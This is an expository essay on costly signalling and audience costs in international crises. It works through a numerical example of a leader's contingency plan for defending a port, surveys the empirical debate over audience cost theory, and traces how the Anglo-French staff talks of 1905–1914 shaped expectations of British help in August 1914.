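Quek's main example of installment costs is an American nuclear base in an allied country. He cites a Defense Department figure of $384 million for building nuclear weapons storage at existing local airbases, and estimates that one such base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. The weapons would hardly alter the outcome of a nuclear war, because the United States can strike from a distance, so much of their value lies in showing that the United States cares about its ally. Building the base creates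 a sunk cost, but when Washington announces it, the ally can rely only on the prospect of future payments.

The ally therefore has to judge whether the payments will continue, a doubt that doesn't arise with money already spent. It can be confident they will if closing the base would cost more than keeping it. Otherwise a later government might stop paying, so the signal needs other support, such as a public pledge.

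Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Sunk, audience and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

### When free words carry information

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. It replied privately through diplomatic channels, so no public could punish it for retreating, and sending the message required no sacrifice. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, nevertheless thought that the message had created a "new situation", and from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. If only costly signals conveyed information, Russia should have learned nothing from the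 message.

Robert Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, explains this by the ways a threatened state can respond. In earlier models it could only give way or stand firm, but in practice it can also build up its army, look for new allies or strike first. A government that makes a threat therefore risks turning the other state against it on every matter between them. Germany endangered its friendship with Russia by hinting that it would stand by Austria. If it had cared little about Austria, it would have done better to send a more soothing answer.

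Trager compares this with hiring. An applicant for a well-paid job has a strong incentive to exaggerate his experience. But if the job is for a pilot, an employer can put some trust in the flying hours he claims, because a liar might have to fly the plane. The claim takes no effort to make, but the employer's response to believing it discourages the applicant from lying.

In Trager's model, resolved governments also have a reason to say nothing. A government that is ready to fight may expect a warning to make its opponent prepare for war, so it keeps quiet to catch the opponent unprepared. Sometimes the opponent would have given way if it had known the government would fight, and the silence leads to a war that a private message could have prevented.

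Statements like Germany's reveal existing resolve, but they can also create it. Trager credits Jervis with the idea that if others believe a statement, their response may give the speaker new reasons to act on it. For example, a state that exaggerates its hostility may prompt its neighbour to arm against it, giving the state a real reason to adopt a hostile policy.

### From secret draft to published plan

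While the plan for the port is a draft in a safe, the leader's choice is still between −10 and 0. The staff's time is a sunk cost, but it is tiny and no outsider sees it. Even a firm decision would not deter anyone at this stage. Slantchev points out that a leader who ties her hands has to do it where the rival can see and understand it. Otherwise the rival still expects her to back down, and the two may end up in a war that neither wanted. The rival also cannot conclude from her silence that she is indifferent, because she may be hiding her resolve for the reason Trager found.

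Rehearsing the plan costs money. Slantchev suggests that exercises far from the likely war zone may be the closest thing to a pure sunk cost in military affairs. A promise to repeat them every year adds installment costs. Practice also improves the brigades. If it raises the chance of winning to 0.55, fighting is worth −5 before subtracting the cost of the exercise, which is the same whether the leader fights or stays home. The leader would still stay home, though by a smaller margin.

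The plan can begin to commit her once supplies are in place. The depot made her willing to fight by raising her chance of winning to 0.65, even though she had promised nothing to anybody. A smaller depot that raised her chance only to 0.58 would have left the plan an option. This commitment lasts only as long as the advantage does. If she ships the fuel home, her chance of winning drops back to 0.5, and she will again prefer to back down, which would break no promise.

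Sharing the plan with an ally takes almost no resources and doesn't change her chance of winning, but it can make backing down worse for her. An ally that has read "two brigades deploy within ten days" may close its bases to her or stop supporting her elsewhere if the brigades never come. If she values what she would lose at more than 10, she is committed even with empty depots. The ally may also count on the brigades and move its own garrison from the port to another frontier. Losing the port might then do more damage, enough to raise the port's value to her from 100 to 125. Fighting would then be worth 2.5 to her, so she would go to war for the port even if she faced no penalty for backing down. This is the mechanism Trager takes from Jervis, with an ally in place of an adversary.

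A published plan reaches every audience that could punish a leader for abandoning it, including her own voters. But publication alone may not create much of a penalty. If the plan says the army could send two brigades should the cabinet decide to respond, she can keep them at home without breaking her word, but not if it says the army will send them. The penalty also depends on someone being willing and able to impose it. The same is true of a company's public pledge, such as an AI developer's promise to hold back a dangerous system.

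The penalty for abandoning a published plan can rise long after publication. In Fearon's 1994 model, it grows for as long as the public confrontation lasts. For example, a leader might lose 4 units by abandoning the plan on the day it comes out, 8 once a minister has quoted it in parliament during a crisis, and 12 after another week of warnings, by which point she would lose less by fighting.

Governments do not have to take these steps in order. A government that publishes a plan before buying any fuel may bind itself to a war it is badly prepared for, while filling its depots in secret may make it ready to fight without deterring anybody.

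### Why the planner may not notice

The plan's text can stay the same from the first draft to the last public warning, so a planner who rereads it will find the option he wrote. But the odds of winning, the harm a retreat would do and the value of the port all change, and a planning document normally records none of them. Jervis observed that people who have worked on a plan for a long time tend to think its message is obvious, and that applies here too. The planner knows that he meant "could", and may not check whether "could" still describes his leader's position.

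Small steps can also add up to a commitment. The leader began 10 points short of being willing to fight. Suppose the logistics branch stocks some fuel near the port, which raises the chance of winning to 0.56 and narrows the gap by 6 points. Diplomats then brief the ally, which makes backing down 3 points worse for her. Later a press officer describes the plan in a way that would make a retreat embarrassing, which adds another 2. No single step would have committed her, but together they total 11 points, so she will now fight. Each office acted sensibly within its own job, and the cabinet never met to decide whether to defend the port.

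The budget is a poor guide to how committed the leader has become. It records the money spent on fuel, which is sunk and should not affect her choice, but not the improved odds or the ally's expectations, which do affect it. An expensive exercise may therefore get more scrutiny than a free briefing that commits her far more. A planning staff that wants to preserve the option could ask before each step whether the leader would still be willing to keep the brigades at home after that step and all the earlier ones.

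## Does the signalling theory hold up?

The televised promise in the port example bound the leader only because it was too clear to explain away, her voters would punish her for breaking it, and the rival knew about those voters and drew the right conclusion. Researchers have tested these premises on historical crises, statistical records and survey participants, with uneven results. Audiences do penalise some retreats, but leaders seldom make promises clear enough to test this, and foreign readers interpret signals in widely different ways.

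### Leaders keep a way out

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They concentrated on those the theory should explain most easily, such as crises with a clear ultimatum and a show of force. They found hardly any in which a leader's fear of being caught in an empty threat mattered much. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, had found no threat that committed a government to anything new. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" far more often than they named a military response. Those who issued a plain ultimatum had almost always decided to fight already, and some wanted a justification for attacking.

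Leaders have good reason to be vague early in a crisis, because they don't yet know how much the other side cares. A vague warning lets a leader find out from the rival's response before she commits herself with an ultimatum. A vague warning also makes a retreat easier to justify. She can argue that the rival's action was not the kind she warned about, that she has already responded by milder means, or that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration, for instance, backed away from a threat to Nicaragua once it realised that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there.

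John F. Kennedy did feel pressure to act on his own warning. In September 1962 he said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, knowing that the missiles were there, he told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care", since doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. But his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the administration had said only that it would act. McNamara thought that close surveillance, a naval blockade and a new warning against launching the missiles might be enough to meet that commitment.

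The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar view of great-power crises in a 2012 article, and returned to the question in an essay in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014). Kennedy spoke strongly in public about defending South Vietnam, but Trachtenberg argues that Kennedy never thought this obliged him to prevent the country's defeat no matter what it took. Bronwyn Lewis makes the same case in that forum about Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who on her reading wanted only a "decent interval" before South Vietnam collapsed. The commentators largely agreed, though Richard Betts was only "half convinced". He thought both essays blurred the difference between planning to withdraw without victory and planning to accept defeat.

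Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, turns these doubts into a general claim. He argues that governments would rather keep the freedom to stay out of the wrong war than make their threats more believable by giving it up. In the book's introduction, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, he goes through five devices that Schelling and others thought states used to tie their hands:

- **Brinkmanship**, or deliberately creating a risk that a crisis will slip into war. Reiter finds that no government has done this on purpose since 1945. He denies that Soviet pilots were trying to create such a risk when they flew near Western aircraft during the Berlin blockade of 1948, or that brinkmanship kept China from invading Taiwan in 1954 or 1958.
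- **Alliance treaties and public pledges.** Every alliance since 1945 has wording flexible enough for a member to stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty.
- **Tripwires**, small forces stationed abroad whose deaths would compel their government to intervene. Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe for this purpose.
- **Feigned madness.** Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried it, and it failed each time.
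- **Automatic retaliation.** The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear war.

Reiter allows for exceptions, such as Lyndon Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. Leaders may also tie their hands just enough to make a threat work. Reiter limits the argument to commitments to go to war, where a mistake can be catastrophic, and he doesn't expect it to hold for constitutions or sentencing rules. He also thinks leaders prefer sinking costs, because money spent in advance leaves them free to stay out of a war. Fearon derived the opposite preference from his model.

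Reiter reports no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, once the flexible wording is taken into account. This could mean governments are reliable, but a treaty that lets its members stay out is also very hard to violate. The record should therefore give little reassurance to an ally counting on two brigades.

Slantchev (2012) replied to Trachtenberg in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that leaders would have no reason to avoid audience costs if such costs didn't exist. Reiter accepts much of this argument, since he thinks states avoid some of these devices precisely because they would work. Slantchev also found support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with his threats, and the government suffered heavy political damage at home when it settled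 for less.

The retreats that historians can study may also understate the penalties leaders face for backing down. Suppose many leaders have each made a public threat and, like the leader with the port, are 10 points short of being willing to fight. Those facing a penalty above 10 will fight, and those facing a smaller one will back down. A historian who studied only the retreats would see small penalties even if most of the leaders had faced large ones. Snyder and Borghard answer that this argument goes too far, because the theory requires leaders to run a real risk of punishment, and some of them are punished.

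Gartzke and Lupu argue in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that a leader who planned to use her voters' anger as leverage would be unlikely to write that down, because voters who learned of the plan might refuse to go along. She might also sense that their anger gives her leverage without putting it into words. An archive with no mention of audience costs is therefore weak evidence against them. Gartzke and Lupu are ambivalent about the theory, and they grant that its being so hard to test is a fair criticism.

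These replies suggest that audience costs could still matter, but they don't show that leaders often make binding threats. The critics have better evidence on that point.

### What audiences punish

Michael Tomz's 2007 survey experiment is the best-known evidence that voters penalise leaders for empty threats. American participants read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. About 33% disapproved of the president who had stayed out, compared with about 49% for the one who had made the empty threat. The United States did not resist the invasion in either version, so the threat accounts for the difference. According to Snyder and Borghard, participants who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, his damaged credibility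 or his incompetence.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out in 2016 that the president who broke his word also differs from the other president in having threatened war, which some people dislike whatever happens next. The course notes *Audience costs* call this a "double-barreled" treatment. Kertzer and Brutger separated the two reactions by adding a president who made the threat and carried it out. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two reactions depends on who a leader's supporters are.

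The distinction changes the leader's decision in the port example, where her voters and allies would impose a penalty of 20 if she made a promise and backed down. Suppose that 12 of the 20 is really dislike of her talk of war, which she incurs as soon as she speaks, whether or not she fights. Fighting is now worth −10 − 12 = −22 to her, and backing down is still worth −20, so she backs down. Most of the apparent audience cost is a sunk cost, and the remaining 8 is too small to make her fight.

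Other studies suggest that voters are judging something besides consistency. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes research in which people cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about how well he managed the country's reputation. *Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark, 2021) found that Americans disliked a president's threat to impose tariffs but supported backing down from it. In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz that Snyder and Borghard cite, the penalty for backing down was much smaller when the president could point to new information that made retreat sensible.

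Voters may punish a leader for backing down even if they don't value consistency. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* presents a model in which citizens care only about results, yet always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether they punish her for backing down rather than going to war depends on the costs of war and on what she would be giving up. Only this second penalty can tie her hands, because she chooses between backing down and war after the crisis has begun.

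The Suez crisis of 1956 shows what happened to two leaders whose ultimatum failed. Egypt nationalised the canal in July. At the end of October, Britain and France, which were secretly colluding with Israel, gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal. They also demanded that Egypt let them occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then stopped on 6 November under American financial pressure.

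Neither leader suffered much for the gap between the ultimatum and what followed. In September, 49% of the British public had opposed sending an ultimatum backed by troops, while 34% had supported it. A few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January on grounds of health, perhaps also under mild pressure from hawks in his party, but the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Guy Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March. Critics of both governments mostly attacked the decision to use force or the decision to stop, and hardly mentioned the gap.

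Jimmy Carter did lose public support during the Iran hostage crisis, but probably for reasons other than unfulfilled threats. By January 1980, three months before he publicly raised the prospect of military action to free the hostages, 58% of Americans already thought he should have taken stronger action. A rescue mission failed a week after that threat. Snyder and Borghard argue that his ratings fell because the public was more hawkish than he was and thought him incompetent. They found no direct complaints that his actions had fallen short of his threats, although they acknowledge that pollsters never asked about this.

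If voters would punish a leader equally for losing the port with or without a promise, the promise hasn't tied her hands, because she already had the same reason to fight. Snyder and Borghard find that this is usually the case when audience costs seem to be at work, with a hawkish public demanding a threat and the leader then worrying about failing to carry it out.

Some cases fit the theory better. Albert Wolf argues that Ehud Olmert's failure to carry out his threats during the 2006 Lebanon war played a critical part in the fall of his Israeli government. Wolf also notes that Americans largely approved when Barack Obama backed away from his "red line" over Syrian chemical weapons. Both leaders failed to carry out public threats, so that failure alone cannot explain why only Olmert suffered for it.

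Statisticians have tried to estimate audience costs even though large ones prevent the retreats that would reveal them. Some researchers call audience costs "dark matter" for this reason, according to the American Journal of Political Science's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018). The study it summarises, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimates these costs separately for each country from its disputes, using a model in which leaders anticipate being punished for retreating. A country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it expects to stand firm and its opponent to give way. But opponents also start fewer disputes with it, and the estimates imply that higher audience costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful. A free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and old rivalries all affect the size of these costs. The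 study calculates how large audience costs would have to be if leaders behave as the model assumes, so it can't independently confirm that they do.

### Whether the other side notices

A penalty at home deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. In 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did pay attention to British public opinion, but it encouraged him, because Prime Minister Anthony Eden's accountability to voters made his ultimatum less believable. After watching films of a huge anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square, Nasser cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

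Khrushchev did not make full use of the information he had. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him that putting missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States, but he put them there anyway. In Vienna in 1961, Kennedy had told him not to demand concessions that would weaken him at home. Khrushchev assured Kennedy that a withdrawal from Berlin would not involve American prestige and that everybody would understand. Mao, by one account, took criticism in the Indian press as a sign that the Indian government supported Tibetan rebels, which is the mistake Jervis described of seeing another state as more centralised than it is.

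Slantchev thinks Trachtenberg can't claim both that leaders avoid public threats because the threats would commit them and that opponents ignore such threats. If the threats do commit leaders, it's unclear why opponents would fail to notice, and if opponents are right to ignore them, leaders have no need to avoid making them. Snyder and Borghard's cases suggest how both claims could be true. A leader knows her own voters well, while a foreign autocrat may know little about them or misjudge what they want. She could then commit herself to fighting without giving him any reason to back down.

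Early statistical studies seemed to show that democracies do better in crises. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the standard data sets behind these studies consisted largely of disputes in which nobody had made a relevant threat. In their 2012 article, they used new data that recorded only demands backed by a threat of force, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

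This result weakens the claim about democracies more than it weakens the idea of audience costs, because we would expect equal success rates if both kinds of government could tie their hands, as well as if neither could. Slantchev notes that Fearon's model does not distinguish between types of government, and that Fearon offered the link to democracy as a "plausible working hypothesis". Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that scholars have underestimated how far non-democracies can generate these costs.

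Two studies compared tying hands with sinking costs more directly. In the master's thesis *Strength in Signals*, Post (2014) sorted land, sea and air shows of force by how much they cost and how far they tied a government's hands. More expensive displays worked no better, but targets complied more often when a display tied the government's hands in some way. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) found that a defence pact with a nuclear power helped deter attacks, but stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory did not add to this effect.

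If Reiter is right, leaders prefer the kind of signal that does less to persuade an opponent. But both studies are weakened by the fact that governments choose their signals. Those that sign pacts or send troops ashore may have cared more to begin with, and opponents may be responding to that rather than to the signal.

It is also unclear why defence pacts deter, since Reiter finds that the text of every one leaves the allies a way out. Adversaries may read the treaties as firmer than the drafters made them. Or they may look past the text to the interests that led the allies to sign, or to the joint exercises and bases that often come with a pact. Fuhrmann and Sechser's comparison cannot separate these explanations, and how much the wording of a published plan matters depends on which one is right.

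In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how governments judged their opponents' threats in the crises of the 1930s, over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and over Cuba. He found that they looked mainly at the opponent's power to carry out a threat and its interest in doing so, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials kept taking him seriously as Soviet power grew.

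Press's argument is more about reputation than current pledges. A rival that ignores what the leader did ten years ago could still notice that a promise she made yesterday has raised her stake in the port. But his findings suggest that a rival reading her plan will check the ferries and brigades before her record.

### The same signal, different readers

Most experiments on signalling have used members of the public, who don't decide on war. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) ran theirs with current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, as well as ordinary Israelis. Both public threats and military mobilisation made the politicians think a foreign leader was more resolved. This is the best direct evidence that people with experience of power read costly signals roughly as the models predict. But the politicians varied considerably in how credible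 they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this variation better than their military or political experience did.

Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun (2020) found a sharper division among Americans judging Iran's intentions after the 2015 nuclear agreement. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed the least reassurance, and opinions moved further apart. This happened even though the agreement required Iran to make costly concessions, which should have reassured people who distrusted Iran.

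Under Bayes' rule, the same conciliatory step can narrow or widen the gap between two observers' beliefs. Suppose a dove starts with a 60% belief that a rival means to keep an agreement, and a hawk with a 30% belief. The rival then dismantles some equipment. If both think this step is three times as likely from a sincere rival as from an insincere one, the dove's belief rises to 82% and the hawk's to 56%, so the gap narrows from 30 points to 26. But if the hawk suspects a trick and thinks the step is only 1.2 times as likely from a sincere rival, his belief rises to just 34%, and the gap widens to 48 points.

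Both observers calculate correctly, but they disagree about what an insincere rival would be willing to do, much as the observers of a leaked plan disagreed about how often peaceful states write one. In Fearon's model and most of those that followed, every observer has the same understanding of what a signal costs. A government that relies on such a model may correctly calculate what its signal should prove and still persuade only the people who already agreed with it.

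The American experiment tested reassurance, and its participants were not officials. A hawk who discounts a concession might be quick to believe a threat, so the results may not carry over to warnings. The Knesset study tested threats, but on a small group from one country with long experience of war.

### What a vague plan leaves to its readers

Leaders' preference for ambiguity makes sense given the figures in the port example. Suppose the leader says only that an attack would have "the gravest consequences", and there is a 40% chance that voters and allies would treat a failure to send the brigades as a broken promise. The expected penalty for backing down is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Backing down is therefore worth −8 and fighting −10, so she keeps the option of backing down, which she would have lost with a plain promise.

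She can't control how others respond to the vague words. A rival that thinks her weak may take them as an admission that she will stay at home. An ally that needs the brigades may take them as a promise, as many in France took the British foreign secretary Edward Grey's careful phrases before 1914. The vague wording spares her the penalty for breaking a promise, but the ally may still act as if she had made one. If it moves its own garrison away, losing the port may do enough extra damage to make her fight.

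Vague words also have to serve several audiences at once. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Eisenhower at first hedged his threats to defend two small island groups so that doves at home would support him. When he wanted to send China a stronger warning, he said the United States would use tactical nuclear weapons "just as you would use a bullet or anything else". The remark caused an outcry at home and among allies. He then sent an admiral to propose that the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, pull his troops off the islands.

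A plan can keep an option open without being vague if it names the cabinet as the decider and states the conditions. Readers then have less to fill in, but the government gives up whatever deterrence or comfort a firmer reading would have provided. Governments that want that benefit without the obligation have a reason to leave out who decides. An outsider who reads "two brigades deploy within ten days" often can't tell whether the drafters omitted the cabinet on purpose or by mistake.

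## Plans that allies take as promises

Before the First World War, British ministers told France several times, including in writing in 1912, that the plans British and French officers were making together bound neither government. French leaders acknowledged this but still expected help. In August 1914 the French ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, claimed that Britain had promised to protect the French coast, and senior British officials thought it would be dishonourable to stand aside.

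### How the talks began

In 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in an agreement that became known as the Entente. Britain promised diplomatic support for French aims in Morocco, but no military help. Germany tested the agreement in March 1905, when the Kaiser landed at Tangier and declared his support for Moroccan independence. On 17 May the British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, discussed the situation with the French ambassador, Paul Cambon. *The Anglo-French Military and Naval Staff Conversations, 1906-1914* (Bider, 1956) compares the two men's differing accounts of the conversation. Lansdowne wrote that the governments should discuss in advance any contingencies they might face. Cambon told Paris that if there were serious reason to expect an unjustified attack, Britain would be ready to agree with France on measures to take. Lansdowne tried to correct him a week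 later, explaining that he had meant discussion in anticipation of trouble more than a response to aggression. *The Millstone*, a history of British naval policy in the Mediterranean, calls this distinction practically invisible.

The soldiers soon went further. In December 1905 Sir George Clarke began holding secret meetings about direct military aid to France. Clarke was secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed strategy. General James Grierson, head of military operations at the War Office, met the French military attaché, Victor Huguet, supposedly by chance. Grierson told him that a small British force could join the left wing of the French army. Clarke told the new foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, about the unofficial talks on 9 January 1906. The next day Cambon asked Grey whether Britain would back its diplomatic support with force.

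Grey would not promise to help France, but he told both Cambon and the German ambassador that he thought the British public would rally to France if Germany forced a war on it over Morocco. Eight years later, he told the House of Commons that the French had made a good point in reply (Hansard, 1914). They argued that if he thought public opinion might one day allow him to send help, the experts had to talk in advance, or he would be unable to send it even if he wished to. Grey authorised the talks on the understanding that they left both governments free.

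Historians still disagree about which ministers knew of the talks. Grey said in 1914 that he had consulted Prime Minister Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, War Secretary Lord Haldane and H. H. Asquith, then chancellor of the exchequer. The letters cited in *The British Cabinet and the Anglo-French Staff Talks, 1905–1914* (1985) suggest that the consultation was slower. The earliest firm evidence that Campbell-Bannerman knew is Clarke's report of a conversation with him on 27 January, more than a week after Grey had given his approval. One historian counts three ministers who knew and another counts six, and only the longer list includes Asquith. The full cabinet did not discuss the talks until 1911.

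Campbell-Bannerman disliked the stress on joint preparations, which he thought came "very close to an honourable understanding". Grey also saw the danger, writing in February 1906 that the French expected British support in a war over Morocco and would never forgive Britain if it disappointed them. He attributed this expectation to the Entente itself and the public displays of affection that followed it.

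### Planning without deciding

In July 1907 the general staff sent Grey a revised scheme for shipping the army to France, with a covering note that the scheme did not bind the government. He approved the note, and the staff informed Huguet. Yet in 1911 Grey told Asquith, by then prime minister, that he had never known what the officers had settled.

Asquith also kept the decision open, ruling in 1909 that if Germany attacked France, the government of the day would decide whether to send an army or rely on the navy alone. As *The Millstone* points out, French planners then had to prepare for fighting alone, with British naval help, or with both the British navy and army. General Ferdinand Foch told a British attaché in April 1911 that France would have to reserve trains for the British troops, but could not do so without an assurance that they would come.

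General Henry Wilson, who took over military operations in 1910, wanted that assurance given. On 23 August 1911, during the second Moroccan crisis, he told a group of ministers that Britain should send six infantry divisions and a cavalry division, and should mobilise on the same day as France. Ministers whom Asquith had not invited found out and objected. In November the cabinet resolved that staff talks must not commit Britain to intervene, directly or indirectly, and that officers must not discuss joint action without cabinet approval.

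Asquith had already told Grey in September that the talks seemed "rather dangerous". Grey replied that forbidding them would create consternation. He admitted that the talks and ministers' speeches had given the French "an expectation of support", but he did not see how that could be helped.

Parliament heard nothing of this. On 30 March 1911 a Labour member, Frederick Jowett, asked whether any understanding, expressed or implied, had obliged Britain to send troops to France when Grey came into office. Grey replied, according to Hansard (1911), that there was no engagement beyond the published agreement of 1904. Jowett had asked only about December 1905, when Grey took office, so Grey could answer without mentioning the talks he had authorised a month later. Asquith had likewise told the House in 1910 that no secret treaty or convention of the kind existed. Both answers were accurate about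 engagements, but they gave members no sign that the two general staffs had agreed on ports and railways.

### The fleets and the letters

Naval movements created a second, more awkward kind of reliance. As Germany enlarged its fleet, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, decided in 1912 to bring battleships home from the Mediterranean. France had already moved its best squadrons to Toulon, on its Mediterranean coast, and now sent six obsolete battleships from Brest to join them, leaving only torpedo flotillas to guard its Channel and Atlantic coasts. Britain no longer kept a Mediterranean fleet that could deal with a combination of enemies there without help.

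British and French officials disagreed over whether France had moved its ships because it was counting on Britain. Churchill maintained that each navy had acted in its own interest, and that France could not have made better arrangements if Britain had not existed. Cambon pointed to talks in 1908 in which the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Sir John Fisher, had wanted France to take charge of the whole Mediterranean. The historian Samuel Williamson, quoted in *The Millstone*, found that a French naval council had first chosen to concentrate there in 1906, without British prompting. Raymond Poincaré, then the French premier, admitted that the latest move was spontaneous, but said that France would not have made it if it had not supposed that Britain would stand by France against an unprovoked attack.

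Churchill predicted that France might say it had left its northern coast defenceless by agreement with the British naval authorities and could not bring its ships back in time. He thought this argument would probably be decisive whatever the two governments wrote down, and complained that Britain had "the obligations of an alliance without its advantages".

On 22 November 1912 Grey sent Cambon a letter that the cabinet had approved. He wrote that consultation between experts was not an engagement to act "in a contingency that has not yet arisen and may never arise". He added that the positions of the two fleets did not rest on an engagement to co-operate in war. An earlier draft agreement had included Churchill's claim that the two countries had placed their fleets independently, but Grey's letter omitted it.

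The letter's one undertaking was that if either government had grave reason to expect an unprovoked attack, or something that threatened the general peace, it would immediately discuss with the other whether to act together. In the last sentence, Grey wrote that the governments would then consider the general staffs' plans and decide what effect to give them. This describes a contingency plan almost exactly, and Cambon replied in similar terms. Helfferich's German pamphlet *Die Entstehung des Weltkrieges im Lichte der Veröffentlichungen der Dreiverbandmächte* reprints Grey's whole letter.

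### The first days of August

On 29 July 1914, with Austria-Hungary at war with Serbia, the colonial secretary, Lewis Harcourt, wrote that Grey meant to tell the German ambassador that afternoon not to assume that Britain would stay out, and Cambon not to assume that it would come in. Harcourt, who opposed intervention, called this a sound and honest position in his journal, which the historian John Young edited as *Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*. Asquith's notes of 31 July describe a painful interview in which Grey told Cambon that Britain could give no pledges. Poincaré, now president, conceded in a letter to King George V that the military and naval arrangements left the British government completely free, though he pleaded with it to stand beside France.

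On the morning of 1 August, Asquith wrote to the chief of the general staff that the government was "in no way committed" to sending the British Expeditionary Force, as Young relates in *The Asquith Cabinet and the Decision to send an Expeditionary Force*. That afternoon Grey told Cambon that the cabinet could not propose at that moment to send an army to the Continent. Henry Wilson (1914) saw Cambon the same day and noted in his diary that Cambon was very bitter. Cambon took his "petit papier", Grey's 1912 letter, to Sir Arthur Nicolson, the most senior official at the Foreign Office. He claimed that France had moved its fleet at Britain's request, on the understanding that Britain would protect France's northern and western coasts, but the letter contained no such understanding.

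Nicolson seems to have believed that Grey had told Cambon more than he had put in writing. According to Henry Wilson's diary for 2 August, Nicolson reminded Grey that he had "over and over again" promised Cambon to stand by France if Germany was the aggressor. Grey reportedly answered, "Yes, but he has nothing in writing". Keith Wilson (1977) cites the entry in *To the western front* and observes that Grey did not deny the claim.

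Henry Wilson was reporting another man's conversation, and both he and Nicolson were angry with the government. In April Nicolson had told the British ambassador in Russia that the arrangement with France went little further than an exchange of views between staffs, although he was then trying to discourage the Russians from seeking one of their own. But the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, reported that Poincaré had told him in 1912 of a verbal agreement by which Britain would help France on land and at sea if Germany attacked, though Poincaré had reason to impress an ally. Grey may well have gone further in conversation than in his letters, but the evidence does not establish what he said, or whether he made British help depend on public opinion, as he had in 1906.

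On 2 August the cabinet agreed to let Grey assure Cambon that the British fleet would give all the protection it could if the German fleet came into the Channel or through the North Sea to attack French coasts or shipping. Asquith wrote in his notes that day that the cabinet had agreed "with some difficulty". The assurance depended on Parliament's support and did not bind Britain to act until the German fleet did. Henry Wilson (1914) heard a version of it and scornfully asked in his diary, "What is the difference between the French coast and the French frontier?"

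Grey revealed the staff talks to the Commons the next day. He read out the 1912 letter to show that members were free to decide, but left out its last sentence, which was about the general staffs' plans. He later suggested that an interruption had made him omit it, and Hansard records a member asking for the letter's date at exactly that point. Young suspects that Grey left the sentence out on purpose. If so, he did not conceal it for long, because the British government published it in papers from which Helfferich could copy it.

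Grey asked each member to look into his own heart to judge how far friendship with France created an obligation. He felt that Britain could not stand by while a German fleet bombarded coasts that France had left undefended because it trusted Britain. He also appealed to British interests, warning that if Britain gave no assurance, the French fleet might leave the Mediterranean just when British trade there needed it. Ramsay MacDonald, who led the Labour members, replied that no such friendship could justify one nation going to war for another. Britain declared war on 4 August, after German troops had entered Belgium.

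### Honour, interest and Belgium

Grey's critics, among them the former lord chancellor Lord Loreburn, accused him of letting Britain slide into a moral commitment to France. Huguet agreed, writing that the talks had been "an undertaking of sorts, at any rate a moral one". The historian John Terraine argued that staff talks that achieve anything must shape real plans, and so amount to an undertaking even if nobody signs one. The historian Trevor Wilson answered that the French had received two contradictory impressions, and that Britain had no duty to accept the one they preferred. People involved in British planning had disagreed at the time. Major Grant-Duff of the Committee of Imperial Defence wrote in 1911 that everyone had always understood the talks to commit nobody. In 1913 Lord Esher, a member of the same committee, could not see how Britain could honourably escape what its general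 staff had arranged.

Records of the cabinet's discussions give little support to the idea that the army talks obliged Britain to fight. On 1 August ministers ruled out sending the army, which they would have found hard to do if they had felt obliged. They approved four divisions only on 6 August, two days after declaring war. Young argues that Asquith, Grey and Haldane had deliberately put off the question to keep the cabinet from breaking up. To win consent, Asquith told his colleagues that the force would stay within reach of the sea, and he mentioned a possible landing at Antwerp to help the Belgians. He would hardly have played down the link with France if his colleagues had believed they owed France an army. The staff plans had more influence on where the troops went once the cabinet had agreed to send them, and the force soon took its place on the left of the French army.

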